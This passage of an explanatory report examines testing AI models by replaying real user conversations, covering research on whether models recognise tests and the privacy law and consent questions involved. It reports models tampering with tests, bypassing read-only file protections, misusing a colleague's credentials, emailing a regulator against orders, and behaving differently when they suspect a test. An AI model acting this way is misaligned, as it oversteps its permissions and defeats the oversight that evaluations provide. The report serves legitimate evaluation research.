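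Real conversations can also seem implausible. Kissane and colleagues had models compare pairs of real transcripts for realism. Sonnet 4.5 consistently ranked harmful requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions, with conversations involving users in unusual or vulnerable situations in between. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. When Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 answered real users' opening messages from harmful WildChat conversations, about 1% of each model's responses mentioned being tested.

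These mistakes make the win rate harder to interpret, because a judge can score well by assuming that the more alarming transcript is the test. They are less of a problem for a replay. Souly and colleagues argue that if a test contains the same mix of tasks as real use, suspicion caused by the tasks will arise about equally often in both, so the test remains a fair guide. Replaying a random sample of recent conversations comes close to meeting that condition, while a collection of scenarios about sabotage or shutdown does not, because such situations are rare in ordinary use.

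The pharmacist's conversation could raise both kinds of suspicion. A safety test might involve a complaint to a regulator about missing opioids, so a model could suspect a test even when talking to the real pharmacist. A replay should reproduce that reaction. But if software had replaced Marrick's name and the town's with obvious placeholders, the model might become suspicious for a reason that would never arise in real use.

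### Whether a realistic test predicts behaviour

Evaluators want realistic tests because they expect a model that can't recognise a test to behave as it would outside the test. This reason applies only if recognising a test changes how a model behaves, and the evidence that it does is mixed.

In the experiment by Kissane and colleagues, raising the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the tests. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tampered slightly more often in the more realistic audits, but the error bars were wide. The judge could still pick out the more realistic audits about two times in three, so they may not have been realistic enough to change the models' behaviour. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might alter its behaviour only when it is more than 99% sure which situation it is in.

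Ahlqvist and colleagues did see behaviour change when they spent extra computation on making each step of an audit more realistic. The win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8, from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Scores for concerning behaviour went up for the first three models and down for GPT-5.5. The audits had also become longer, more gradual and less blunt, so the higher scores don't establish that the first three models had been behaving better because they suspected a test. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier misconduct consisted of drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, which it took when it found documented wrongdoing, was flatly ordered to drop the matter and had no human to turn to. The realistic audits never produced that combination. Sonnet 4.6 more readily went along with harmful requests when they were buried in routine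 work. The researchers had not checked the judges' scores for concerning behaviour or realism against human ratings.

They also cite a study of Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell close to zero with more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave. This result has the same problem, because nudges can cause misbehaviour whether or not the model suspects a test.

A more direct approach is to change the model's awareness of being tested without changing the test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that doing this by adjusting internal activations changed how models performed on safety tasks. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, explain that such results are hard to interpret because suppressing awareness may also change behaviour directly. They identified neurons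 in QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, whose activity changes when the model writes that it is being tested, and held them at their usual level. Remarks about testing almost disappeared, and the model refused fewer harmful requests. But refusals also fell in runs that contained no such remarks, and the remarks accounted for only 4% to 10% of the drop. Some of the same neurons also push the model towards refusing, and when the team preserved that part of their output, about half of the lost refusals came back.

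Editing the written reasoning avoids this problem but hasn't settled the question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly, and another in which the same kind of edit had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. The effect probably varies with the model and the task.

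Even if recognizing a test always changed a model's behavior, preventing that recognition wouldn't be enough to make a forecast accurate. OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.4 predicted that the model would mention being tested in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 2.2. The simulation was therefore realistic by the only measure of awareness that the team forecast, but it badly underestimated calculator hacking.

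In a clearer case, Lim and Neo steered their continued coding sessions towards three situations whose average win rates differed by less than two percentage points. But the misbehaviour rates, which varied by model, were 1% to 6% for using a colleague's credentials and 87% to 94% for getting around a file's read-only protection. In some of the credentials sessions, the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the credentials, so it had no opportunity to misuse them.

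The read-only result also depended on a single rule. When Lim and Neo added a project instruction not to edit read-only files or change their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the protection altogether, and Kimi K3 still bypassed it in 13 of 100 sessions. If someone reworded a real session and lost that instruction, the session might look just as real to a judge, but the measured bypass rate could go from zero to around 90% for two of the three models.

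## What the law allows

The details that make a conversation realistic are usually facts about people, which in the European Union are covered by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR has no special rule for testing AI models, so a developer has to follow its general rules. If Ostley, the pharmacist's town, is in Ireland, the regulator is likely to be Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which is the lead EU authority for many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland.

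The GDPR covers any "processing" of personal data. According to the glossary in the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), that includes storing, altering and consulting it. Copying the pharmacist's conversation into a test set and showing it to a candidate model are therefore both processing. Removing the names from the original with software is also processing, so a developer needs a legal ground for that step even if the result is anonymous.

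### Whether a de-identified transcript is still personal data

Personal data is information about a living person who is identified or identifiable. A person is identifiable if the company or anyone else could identify them by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology available. This test comes from Recital 26 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory passages that courts use to interpret its articles. Data is pseudonymised when a code or false name replaces the real one and someone holds the information needed to reverse the change. Such data generally remains personal data. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data.

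By this test, the developer's own copy of the pharmacist's conversation is almost certainly still personal data. The original stays in her chat history until she deletes it, and an employee with access to both could match them by searching for a sentence from the copy. Even without the original, the details she gave could identify her.

It is less clear how the law treats an outsider who receives only the stripped copy. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this question on September 4, 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, had invited comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It replaced the commenters' names with codes and passed some of the comments to Deloitte, a consultancy, without first telling the commenters. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the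 EU's own institutions, found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them.

The court held that a person's opinions relate to that person, because they express how the person thinks. It also held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it had no reasonable way of identifying the commenters. But the SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected the comments, so that duty depended on whether the SRB could identify them. The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

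For deployment simulation, the ruling helps the recipient more than the developer. An outside evaluator might be able to treat a transcript thoroughly stripped of identifying details as anonymous, but the same text remains personal data for the company that holds the original. The company would also have to tell its users in advance what kinds of recipients would get their data. The pharmacist's conversation would probably be personal data for the evaluator too, unless the software had removed the mentions of the town and the pregnancy.

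In Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, considered whether a model trained on personal data is itself anonymous. It said this depends on the model. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting a person's training data from it, or of obtaining that data through ordinary queries, has to be insignificant. Testing a model does not alter it, so a replay leaves no trace of the pharmacist in the candidate model. The EDPB's test becomes relevant if the developer then trains the model on conversations in which it misbehaved.

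### Consent and legitimate interest

Every use of personal data needs one of the six lawful bases listed in Article 6 of the GDPR. One of these is consent, which must be a specific and informed choice that the person makes by a clear affirmative act. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Planet49* (2019), a case about cookies, so an opt-out setting can't provide consent. A developer could ask users to opt in, but could then test only on conversations from people who agreed.

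Legitimate interest, under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, is the realistic legal basis for most developers. It requires a three-step test, which the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 applies to AI models. Little is settled beyond the steps themselves, and no EU court has published a ruling on replaying users' conversations to test a model.

The developer must first name an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Testing whether a new model will lie to users about having checked a regulation should easily qualify. The EDPB cites developing a conversational assistant as an example of an interest that may be legitimate, and checking that the assistant is honest seems at least as legitimate.

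Necessity is harder to show. If a less intrusive method would achieve the aim about as well, the developer has to use it. The legal case for using real conversations therefore depends on the same evidence as the technical case. If invented conversations gave equally good forecasts, replaying the pharmacist's conversation would be difficult to justify. OpenAI's mixed results for GPT-5.4 can support either side. Necessity also limits how many conversations a developer can use, and one looking for a fault that occurs once in a thousand replies does not need a million.

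Finally, the developer weighs its interest against the rights of the people in the transcripts. It helps the developer that nobody makes a decision about the pharmacist as a result of the test and that the output is a rate, but she was writing in confidence about her health and her job. Her reasonable expectations also matter, and the EDPB says that giving people the information the law requires does not by itself show that they expect a particular use. De-identification, short retention and an easy way to object all strengthen the developer's case. A random sample deleted after each release is easier to defend than a regression set replayed for years.

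Under Article 21, a person can also object to processing based on legitimate interest. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests.

The closest judicial support comes from Germany, where the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused in urgent proceedings in May 2025 to stop Meta from training its models on adults' public posts on the basis of legitimate interest. Using private chatbot conversations is harder to justify because users have not published them. But testing is less intrusive than training in one respect, because the model does not learn from the text.

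### Testing as a new purpose, and the research rules

Under the GDPR, a company may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. If the company told users at the outset that it would use their conversations to test later models, testing is one of the original purposes. A general phrase about improving services may not be enough. In 2013 the predecessor of the European Data Protection Board wrote that aims such as "improving users' experience" are usually too vague.

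If testing is a new purpose, Article 6(4) requires the company to assess whether it is compatible with the original one. The company must consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences for the person, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation. Answering the pharmacist is closely linked to testing the next version of the product she was using, which favours compatibility. The pregnancy and the allegation against Marrick weigh against it. Opinion 28/2024 expressly leaves compatibility out, so developers have little official guidance on how to weigh these factors for AI.

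The GDPR is more lenient towards scientific research, presuming that reuse for research is compatible with the original purpose if the safeguards in Article 89 are in place. These include using no more data than necessary and pseudonymising it where possible. Companies can qualify, since recital 159 mentions technological development and privately funded research. But in 2020 the EDPS said that research should aim to increase society's knowledge, rather than mainly serve private interests. The study by Williams and colleagues, with registered predictions and published failures, fits that description fairly well, while a routine check before each release looks more like quality control.

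The Commission has proposed a new definition of scientific research, but the governments dropped it from their first draft of the reform, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion.

A developer may have a better argument under the rule for statistical purposes, which carries the same presumption. Recital 162 describes statistical processing as producing aggregate results that are not used to make decisions about a particular person. A misbehaviour rate per 100,000 replies is such a result. But the argument is untested, and it fits a regression set poorly because developers keep the set for its individual conversations.

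### Health data and the colleague who never used the service

Article 9 prohibits processing certain sensitive data, including health data, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Legitimate interest is not on that list. The pharmacist's pregnancy is health data, and so is the statement that Marrick takes opioids. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice decided that a church volunteer had published health data by writing on a website that a colleague had injured her foot and was on half-time leave for medical reasons.

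In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct, so it would protect Marrick even if the allegation is false. The court also held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item. A random sample of several hundred thousand chats will contain many.

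The pharmacist could give explicit consent for her own data, but not for Marrick's. The exception for scientific research requires a supporting EU or national law, so a company can't rely on it just by calling its testing research. If the mention of missing stock amounts to an allegation of theft, Article 10, which restricts the use of data about criminal offences, may also apply.

The main counterargument is an analogy with search engines, which inevitably index sensitive data about strangers. The Court of Justice has accepted that they must deal with such data when the person complains, instead of checking every page beforehand. The Cologne court applied similar reasoning to third parties' data in Meta's training material. It is unsettled whether that reasoning extends to private chats. Even if it does, it helps Marrick little, because he can't complain about a record he doesn't know exists.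 A company that obtains data about someone indirectly must normally notify that person. If that would take disproportionate effort, it must publish a notice instead.

Using health conversations is probably the weakest point in the legal case for deployment simulation in Europe. A developer can try to filter them out, but the filter has to process them first and will miss some. Filtering would also remove many of the conversations in which a false claim does the most harm.

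### The Digital Omnibus and the AI Act

The European Commission proposed changing several of these rules in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. None of the changes described here had become law by early December 2026.

One Commission proposal, based on the Court of Justice's recent rulings on pseudonymised data, would have limited the GDPR to organisations that can actually identify the person. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that it was abandoned after a negative joint opinion from the EDPB and the EDPS. The governments want the EDPB to clarify in guidelines when data counts as anonymised. Barczentewicz argues in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that this gives more power to regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary. The dispute matters less for a developer testing on its own users' conversations, because the developer holds the originals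 and could identify people under either version. *EDPS v SRB* remains in force whatever happens to the proposal.

Another proposal, Article 88c, would recognise legitimate interest as a basis for developing and operating AI systems. The EDPB and EDPS supported it, provided the law included safeguards. National governments opposed it in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By September they were considering a new version, Article 88bis. ETUCE, the European teachers' union federation, objected in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the leaked text left out safeguards that the Commission had proposed, including an exclusion for children.

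The Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, agreed its position on October 21. According to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the position keeps the existing definition of personal data, adds rules on pseudonymisation, and would allow some use of sensitive data in AI training with new safeguards.

Commentators disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI*, a statement of October 23, that the text would make processing "in the context of AI" lawful almost automatically. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes a more modest change, in which Article 6 remains the legal basis and people keep their right to object. On either reading, testing a model before release would probably count as part of developing it.

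Negotiations on a final text can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position. Rudl reports that the position was due in February 2027. But in early December, the Swedish business federation's *Digital Omnibus* reported that Parliament's talks had paused because its largest group, the European People's Party, was divided.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. It does not require tests to use real users' conversations, which weakens any argument that developers can rely on legal obligation, another lawful basis under the GDPR. The AI Act also leaves the GDPR intact and, according to recital 63, does not provide a ground for processing personal data unless it specifically says otherwise. Its specific permissions are narrow, such as using sensitive data to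 detect bias. The testing duty does strengthen a claim of legitimate interest, since a company plainly has a legitimate reason to carry out tests that the law requires.

### Privacy law and contracts in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR. American companies can mostly use their customers' data as they have said they will, so whether a particular use is legal depends heavily on what the company said and when.

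The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. In February 2024 its staff warned that a company may break this ban if it loosens its data practices, for example by starting to use data for AI training, and tells people only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. The warning is guidance, not a rule, but it rests on older cases. In 2004 the FTC reached a settlement with Gateway Learning, which sold "Hooked on Phonics". The company had promised not to share customers' information, rented it to marketers, and then rewrote its policy to permit this. A developer that wants to test on old conversations therefore has to check the policy that applied when users wrote them.

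The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets a business use personal information only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it was collected, or to another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context of collection. The law's list of business purposes includes internal research for technological development and work to verify or maintain the quality or safety of a service. Deployment simulation fits both descriptions well, so the CCPA supports it more firmly than any provision of the GDPR does.

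The CCPA also exempts de-identified information if it cannot reasonably be linked to a particular consumer. The business must take reasonable steps to keep it that way, commit publicly not to re-identify it, and bind recipients by contract. OpenAI's privacy policy makes that public commitment, but the commitment alone would not exempt the pharmacist's conversation, which anyone could still link to her. Marrick would have limited rights if he lived in California, because the right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person making the request, and the company got this information from someone else.

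Contracts can forbid uses of data that privacy law would allow. If the pharmacist had used an account provided by her hospital, the hospital's agreement with the developer might rule out any use of the conversations for model development. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires a hospital to have a contract with any company that handles patient data on its behalf, and the company may use the data only as the contract and the law permit. The company may not de-identify the data for its own purposes unless the contract allows this. HIPAA would not normally apply if the pharmacist typed the same words into a personal account, because the developer would then be acting for her and not for the hospital.

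### The chat logs in *New York Times v. OpenAI*

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and a federal court in Manhattan later combined the case with similar ones. The newspaper and other news organisations wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and the evidence was in users' conversations.

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered temporary chats and conversations that users had chosen to delete. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise customers or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's obligation to save new logs ended on September 26, 2025, with some exceptions, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved.

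The parties also argued over how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. The news organisations had asked for 120 million but accepted OpenAI's offer of a 20 million sample. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample after de-identifying it, and on January 5, 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision. The judges thought that even conversations without copied articles were relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, and that the reduced sample, the de-identification and a protective order restricting access gave users enough protection. Stein also noted that users had submitted their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the government taps.

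The court did not consider whether OpenAI could use the same conversations for testing. But the case shows that a stored transcript can reach people whom neither the user nor the developer chose, and that a court order can override a promise to delete it. A regression set kept for years would be open to the same kind of demand in any lawsuit where it was relevant. If the pharmacist's conversation had been in the sample, the news organisations' lawyers and experts could have received a copy without Marrick's name, but perhaps with enough detail to identify both Marrick and the pharmacist.

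### Lawsuits over human review

In September 2026, news outlets reported on Project Lily, in which outside contractors read ChatGPT conversations to evaluate OpenAI's models. OpenAI acknowledged that some sensitive information might remain visible after anonymisation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026).

Two ChatGPT users then filed a proposed class action. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their conversations, because people at other companies review millions of them without users' consent. A court would have to approve the class before the two could represent anyone else. The complaint is about human readers, so it would not automatically extend to a replay in which only models read the text. But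 evaluators often need people to check the judge model's decisions, and the claim that OpenAI misled users could apply to any use those users did not expect.

Plaintiffs in privacy cases often sue under wiretap law, partly because the CCPA lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches. California's Invasion of Privacy Act bars outsiders from intercepting a conversation without the consent of everyone in it, and allows damages of $5,000 per violation. A separate suit against OpenAI uses this law and its federal counterpart. According to ClawBeat's *Humans Are Reading Your ChatGPT Chats, Lawsuit Claims* (2026), the suit alleges that tracking tools on the ChatGPT website disclosed users' queries to Meta and Google.

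Wiretap law fits internal testing less well. The developer can argue that it is a party to the conversation because it runs the service the user is writing to. It also replays a stored record instead of intercepting a message in transit. Outside contractors have a weaker argument that they are parties. Some California courts treat a contractor as an extension of the company that hired it, while others ask whether the contractor could use the data for its own purposes.

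A parent filed another proposed class action against OpenAI on October 13, 2026, on behalf of two children in Hawaii, aged 12 and 16. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors under California law and that OpenAI trained models on children's data without valid parental consent, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026). If a court agreed, a developer could not rely on those terms to justify testing on minors' conversations either, and it would first have to identify which conversations came from minors.

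No regulator is known to have acted on the reports about human review. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) says that many of their accusations echo earlier claims against Meta, so the timing alone does not show that the suits were a response to Project Lily.

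## What users have agreed to

Developers can often legally test on users' conversations without their consent, for example by relying on legitimate interest, but this doesn't mean the users have agreed in the ordinary sense. People normally count as agreeing to something only if they know roughly what it is and could have refused without losing much. Most would also want to be able to change their minds.

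Suppose the pharmacist from Ostley used a personal ChatGPT account and never opened its settings. OpenAI can use her conversation to improve its models because she didn't opt out, but she may not have known that it used conversations this way.

### What the companies' policies permit

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University reviewed 28 policies and help pages from six American chatbot developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They found that all six developers appeared to train on users' conversations by default. Important details were often missing from the main privacy policy, and OpenAI's rules were spread across at least six documents. The study compares companies' written policies, not their actual practices, and the researchers sometimes had very little text to work from. Amazon's privacy policy, for example, didn't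 mention AI training, so they relied on a notice inside its chatbot.

Until autumn 2025, Anthropic was the exception, training on consumers' chats only if they had opted in or if the chats had been flagged by its safety systems or reported by users. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until October 8 to accept new terms and decide whether to allow training. After that date, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. For those who allowed training, Anthropic extended retention from 30 days to five years, but only for new or resumed chats.

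Anthropic described this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may now use chats unless the user disables the setting. Both descriptions are fair. Permission is now the default, but every user was presented with the choice, so their agreement is better informed than if they had left a setting unchanged without ever seeing it.

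The table below compares the rules for personal accounts. The Google column combines Google's help pages (Google, 2026) with reporting by Notebookcheck on retention and by PolitiFact on temporary chats. The Meta column draws on the Stanford study and Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025). The Microsoft column describes the company's policies as of May 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
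|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | On | On | On | On | On |
| Purposes named | Training, for accuracy, capabilities and safety | Training, safeguards and research | Improving Google's AI services | Training and improving its models | Training |
| Retention | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | 18 months unless the user changes it | As long as Meta considers necessary | Limited |
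| Still used after an opt-out | Chats the user rates; some cybersecurity sessions | Chats that Anthropic flags or the user rates | Chats used to protect Google, its users and the public | No clear opt-out in the US | Not covered by King and colleagues |
| Excluded | Business, Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and API; temporary chats | Work, Government, Education and API; incognito chats | Temporary and signed-out chats | Private messages, unless someone in the chat shares them with Meta's AI | Signed-in users under 18; contents of uploaded files |

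The purposes in the table do not include testing an unreleased model. OpenAI tells consumers that their conversations help make its models safer, but it describes the use as training. It is more specific with organisations that choose to share their API data, telling them that the data will help measure model quality and inform "future evaluation and training of models". OpenAI could easily give consumers the same information.

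Anthropic's policy is ambiguous in a different way. According to the copy published by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, the version in force since July 2026 lets users opt out of having their chats used "to train and improve" models. But it lists research that excludes model training as a separate purpose with its own legal basis, so users who opt out can't tell whether their conversations could still be used in a test. In its deployment simulations, OpenAI resolved the same ambiguity in users' favour by sampling only from people who allow their chats to be used for model improvement.

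Business customers get more privacy protection by default than consumers, who have to seek it out. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system.

### Uses that continue after an opt-out

If someone clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation even if that person has opted out. Anthropic stores an entire rated conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* (2026).

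Suppose the pharmacist had opted out, then discovered that the chatbot had never checked the regulation, and clicked thumbs down. She would be complaining about one sentence, but OpenAI could use everything before it, including what she said about her pregnancy and the allegation against Marrick. Her conversation would also be a natural addition to the regression set that OpenAI builds from users' reports of factual errors. Clicking the button is at least deliberate, but probably few people understand that it releases the whole conversation.

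Users have no say in whether a company's software flags their conversations. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years and the scores its classifiers gave them for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Its help pages say it uses flagged chats to better detect violations and enforce its rules. The policy text published by ConductAtlas is broader and includes using them to "advance AI safety research", which could easily cover misalignment tests. Anthropic separates flagged text from the user's ID but may reconnect the two to enforce its terms. The exception for flagged chats is older than the opt-out default, since Anthropic already had it when it otherwise promised not to train on chats.

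OpenAI has a smaller exception of this kind. *Data controls in ChatGPT* says that, whatever the user's setting, the company may use sessions in Daybreak, a programme for more sensitive security work, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse.

When a user turns off Google's "Keep Activity" setting, Google still keeps a copy of each chat in the user's account for 72 hours. It can still use the chats, with help from human reviewers, to protect itself, its users and the public. The setting also doesn't control whether Google turns chats into anonymised data for improving its services. If Google regarded a transcript stripped of identifying details as anonymous, turning off the setting apparently wouldn't keep that transcript out of a test.

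### Project Lily and automated testing

In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published by the news site 404 Media on September 14, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation. The contractors rate and criticise the replies, partly to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as a person. Cox had seen internal documents and some of the prompts, which included sensitive personal details.

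The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI replied that it tries to remove personal information first, but admits this doesn't always work. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

OpenAI discloses this practice on a help page about consumer data, which lists improving model performance among the reasons its staff and outside providers may read chats, unless the user has opted out. OpenAI also asks people there not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed. Someone who works with the prompts nonetheless told Cox that users probably have no idea this happens. That is one person's impression, but it is easy to believe. The warning is also hard to follow. The pharmacist, for example, couldn't have asked for help with her complaint without mentioning the opioids.

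In Project Lily, people review conversations for quality, whereas deployment simulation uses models for most of the reading and OpenAI reports only totals. A user who would hate for a stranger to read her conversations might not mind a program counting how often a model lies.

The two overlap in practice when people check a judge model's decisions. King and colleagues describe a case at Meta in which contract workers shared chats with journalists, who identified at least one person from them. If the software that prepares the test misses similar identifying details, the people checking the judge model's decisions will see them too.

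### Whether testing needs separate consent

A developer could argue that it doesn't need to ask users separately about safety testing, because the testing protects them, adds little to the exposure they already accept when the company stores their chats, and is what they would expect from a responsible company.

Testing protects users. If a simulation reveals that a new model lies about its tools, the developer can fix the fault before anyone in the pharmacist's position relies on it. But a benefit to users in general isn't the same as permission from one of them. A hospital can't enrol a patient in a trial just because other patients will gain from the results. "Safety" can also be interpreted broadly, and in 2025 Anthropic gave both safer models and better coding as reasons for the same change of terms.

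Companies already monitor for abuse without asking, and rightly, because fraudsters would opt out of fraud detection if they could. This is a weak precedent for testing on the conversations of people who object, because a random sample doesn't depend on any particular person. A developer can leave out everyone who objects and still get a forecast, though a less representative one. The benefit to users is therefore a good reason to test on conversations from people who haven't objected, but a weak reason to override those who have.

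How much a test adds to users' privacy risk depends on how the developer runs it. A random sample that evaluators soon delete adds little to the risk already created by the company holding the text. A regression set adds more because it is a second copy that may remain after the original is deleted.

Developers can reply that they restrict and log access, and that they first strip personal information from the data. OpenAI says it does all of this, but outsiders have little means of checking. Jennifer King, who led the Stanford study, said that "we don't really know" what data companies remove before training (ABC News, *AI chatbots and privacy*, 2026). Her remark was about training, but it applies equally to tests.

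Users' expectations are the hardest part of the argument to assess. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in *Privacy in Context* (2010), is useful here. She defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, rather than as secrecy or control, and argues that each social setting has its own norms about what is appropriate. These norms cover whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, if a patient tells a doctor about an addiction in confidence, the doctor can tell a specialist without breaking the norms, but not the patient's employer.

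The pharmacist told a chatbot about her employer's problems and her own to get a letter written. In a replay, the information stays with the same company, but another model receives it and the purpose is no longer to help her. A developer would compare this with a hospital reviewing old cases to improve its care, which patients broadly accept, but the comparison is only partly convincing. Hospitals have professional duties, ethics committees and a long history from which patients know what to expect, while chatbot companies have had only a few years to develop anything similar.

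Surveys suggest that most people know too little about how companies use their data to have agreed to it in any detail. In seven national surveys between 2003 and 2015, Joseph Turow and colleagues found that more than half of Americans wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy wouldn't share their information without permission. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, about two-thirds of American adults said they understood little or nothing about what companies did with their personal data. None of these surveys covered safety testing, so they aren't evidence that users would object to it. But a company whose only evidence is a privacy policy that hardly anyone reads hasn't shown what its users expect.

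The developer has a better reply under Nissenbaum's theory, which doesn't require consent for every flow of information. She allows that a new flow can be legitimate even if it departs from settled norms, provided that it serves the purposes of the setting at least as well as the old practice did. People go to a chatbot for accurate help, and checking whether the next model will lie to them directly serves that purpose. This reply works for a test of honesty, but it would not work for using the same chats to choose advertisements, even if the company described both uses as improving the service.

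These points make a fair case that a company doesn't need a separate opt-in for testing from adults who have left the general setting on. They don't justify leaving testing out of the setting's description, since mentioning it would take only one more sentence. A separate switch for testing might increase the pool of conversations available for it, because some people who refuse to let a company train a model on their words would probably let it test one with them.

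### People who never had the choice

The argument fails for Marrick because he isn't a user. He doesn't benefit from the test as a user would or expect anything from it, and the pharmacist can't agree for him. According to the policy text from ConductAtlas, Anthropic makes users responsible for having the rights and permissions needed for whatever they enter, but people don't ask a colleague's permission before reporting him.

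Other companies also end up with information about people who didn't provide it. Naidu (2025) notes in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook records what other people tell Meta's AI about a user. Meta explains that someone can also make a private conversation available for training by sharing it with the AI. The others in the conversation have no say. Anthropic has a privacy policy for non-users and a procedure for requests about personal data in its training material, but neither helps someone who, like Marrick, doesn't know about the conversation.

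In Nissenbaum's terms, an allegation like this belongs with the regulator, who can keep it confidential and give Marrick a chance to answer it. He has neither protection if the allegation is in a test set. The developer therefore has a duty to him to remove every detail that could identify him, whatever the pharmacist's settings were.

Children may benefit most from testing but are least able to agree to it. According to the Stanford study, Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18 from training, Google used the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opted in, and Anthropic didn't accept minors but didn't check ages at sign-up. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI mentioned no separate treatment for teenagers, so the researchers inferred that they probably trained on teenagers' chats by default.

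OpenAI now lets a parent manage the model-improvement setting on a linked teen account. Linking is optional and either the parent or the teen can end it, so a 15-year-old with an unlinked account may have the same default as an adult. A child who hasn't noticed the default hasn't meaningfully consented to it. OpenAI says it estimates users' ages, so it could leave out conversations that seem to come from minors unless a parent has agreed. It would then know less about how a new model treats minors, which is a real drawback when testing for faults such as bad answers about self-harm.

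When an employee uses a work account, someone else has agreed on her behalf. If the pharmacist had used her hospital's account, OpenAI would by default have left her conversation out. But the hospital could have chosen to share its data, and she might have had no way to refuse. According to a Google help page, an administrator controls the setting on Google work accounts, and employees may not be able to see how long Google keeps their chats. Anthropic may anonymise an organisation's data for research and keep it longer if the contract permits.

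The employer can reasonably decide whether to share its own business information, but it has a much weaker claim to decide whether to share a conversation about an employee's pregnancy or her fear that it will cut her shifts. If the hospital opted in, the employer she was worried about would have released that conversation. The OpenAI employees whose coding sessions the company replayed may have had a similar problem, since refusing an employer is harder than changing a setting.

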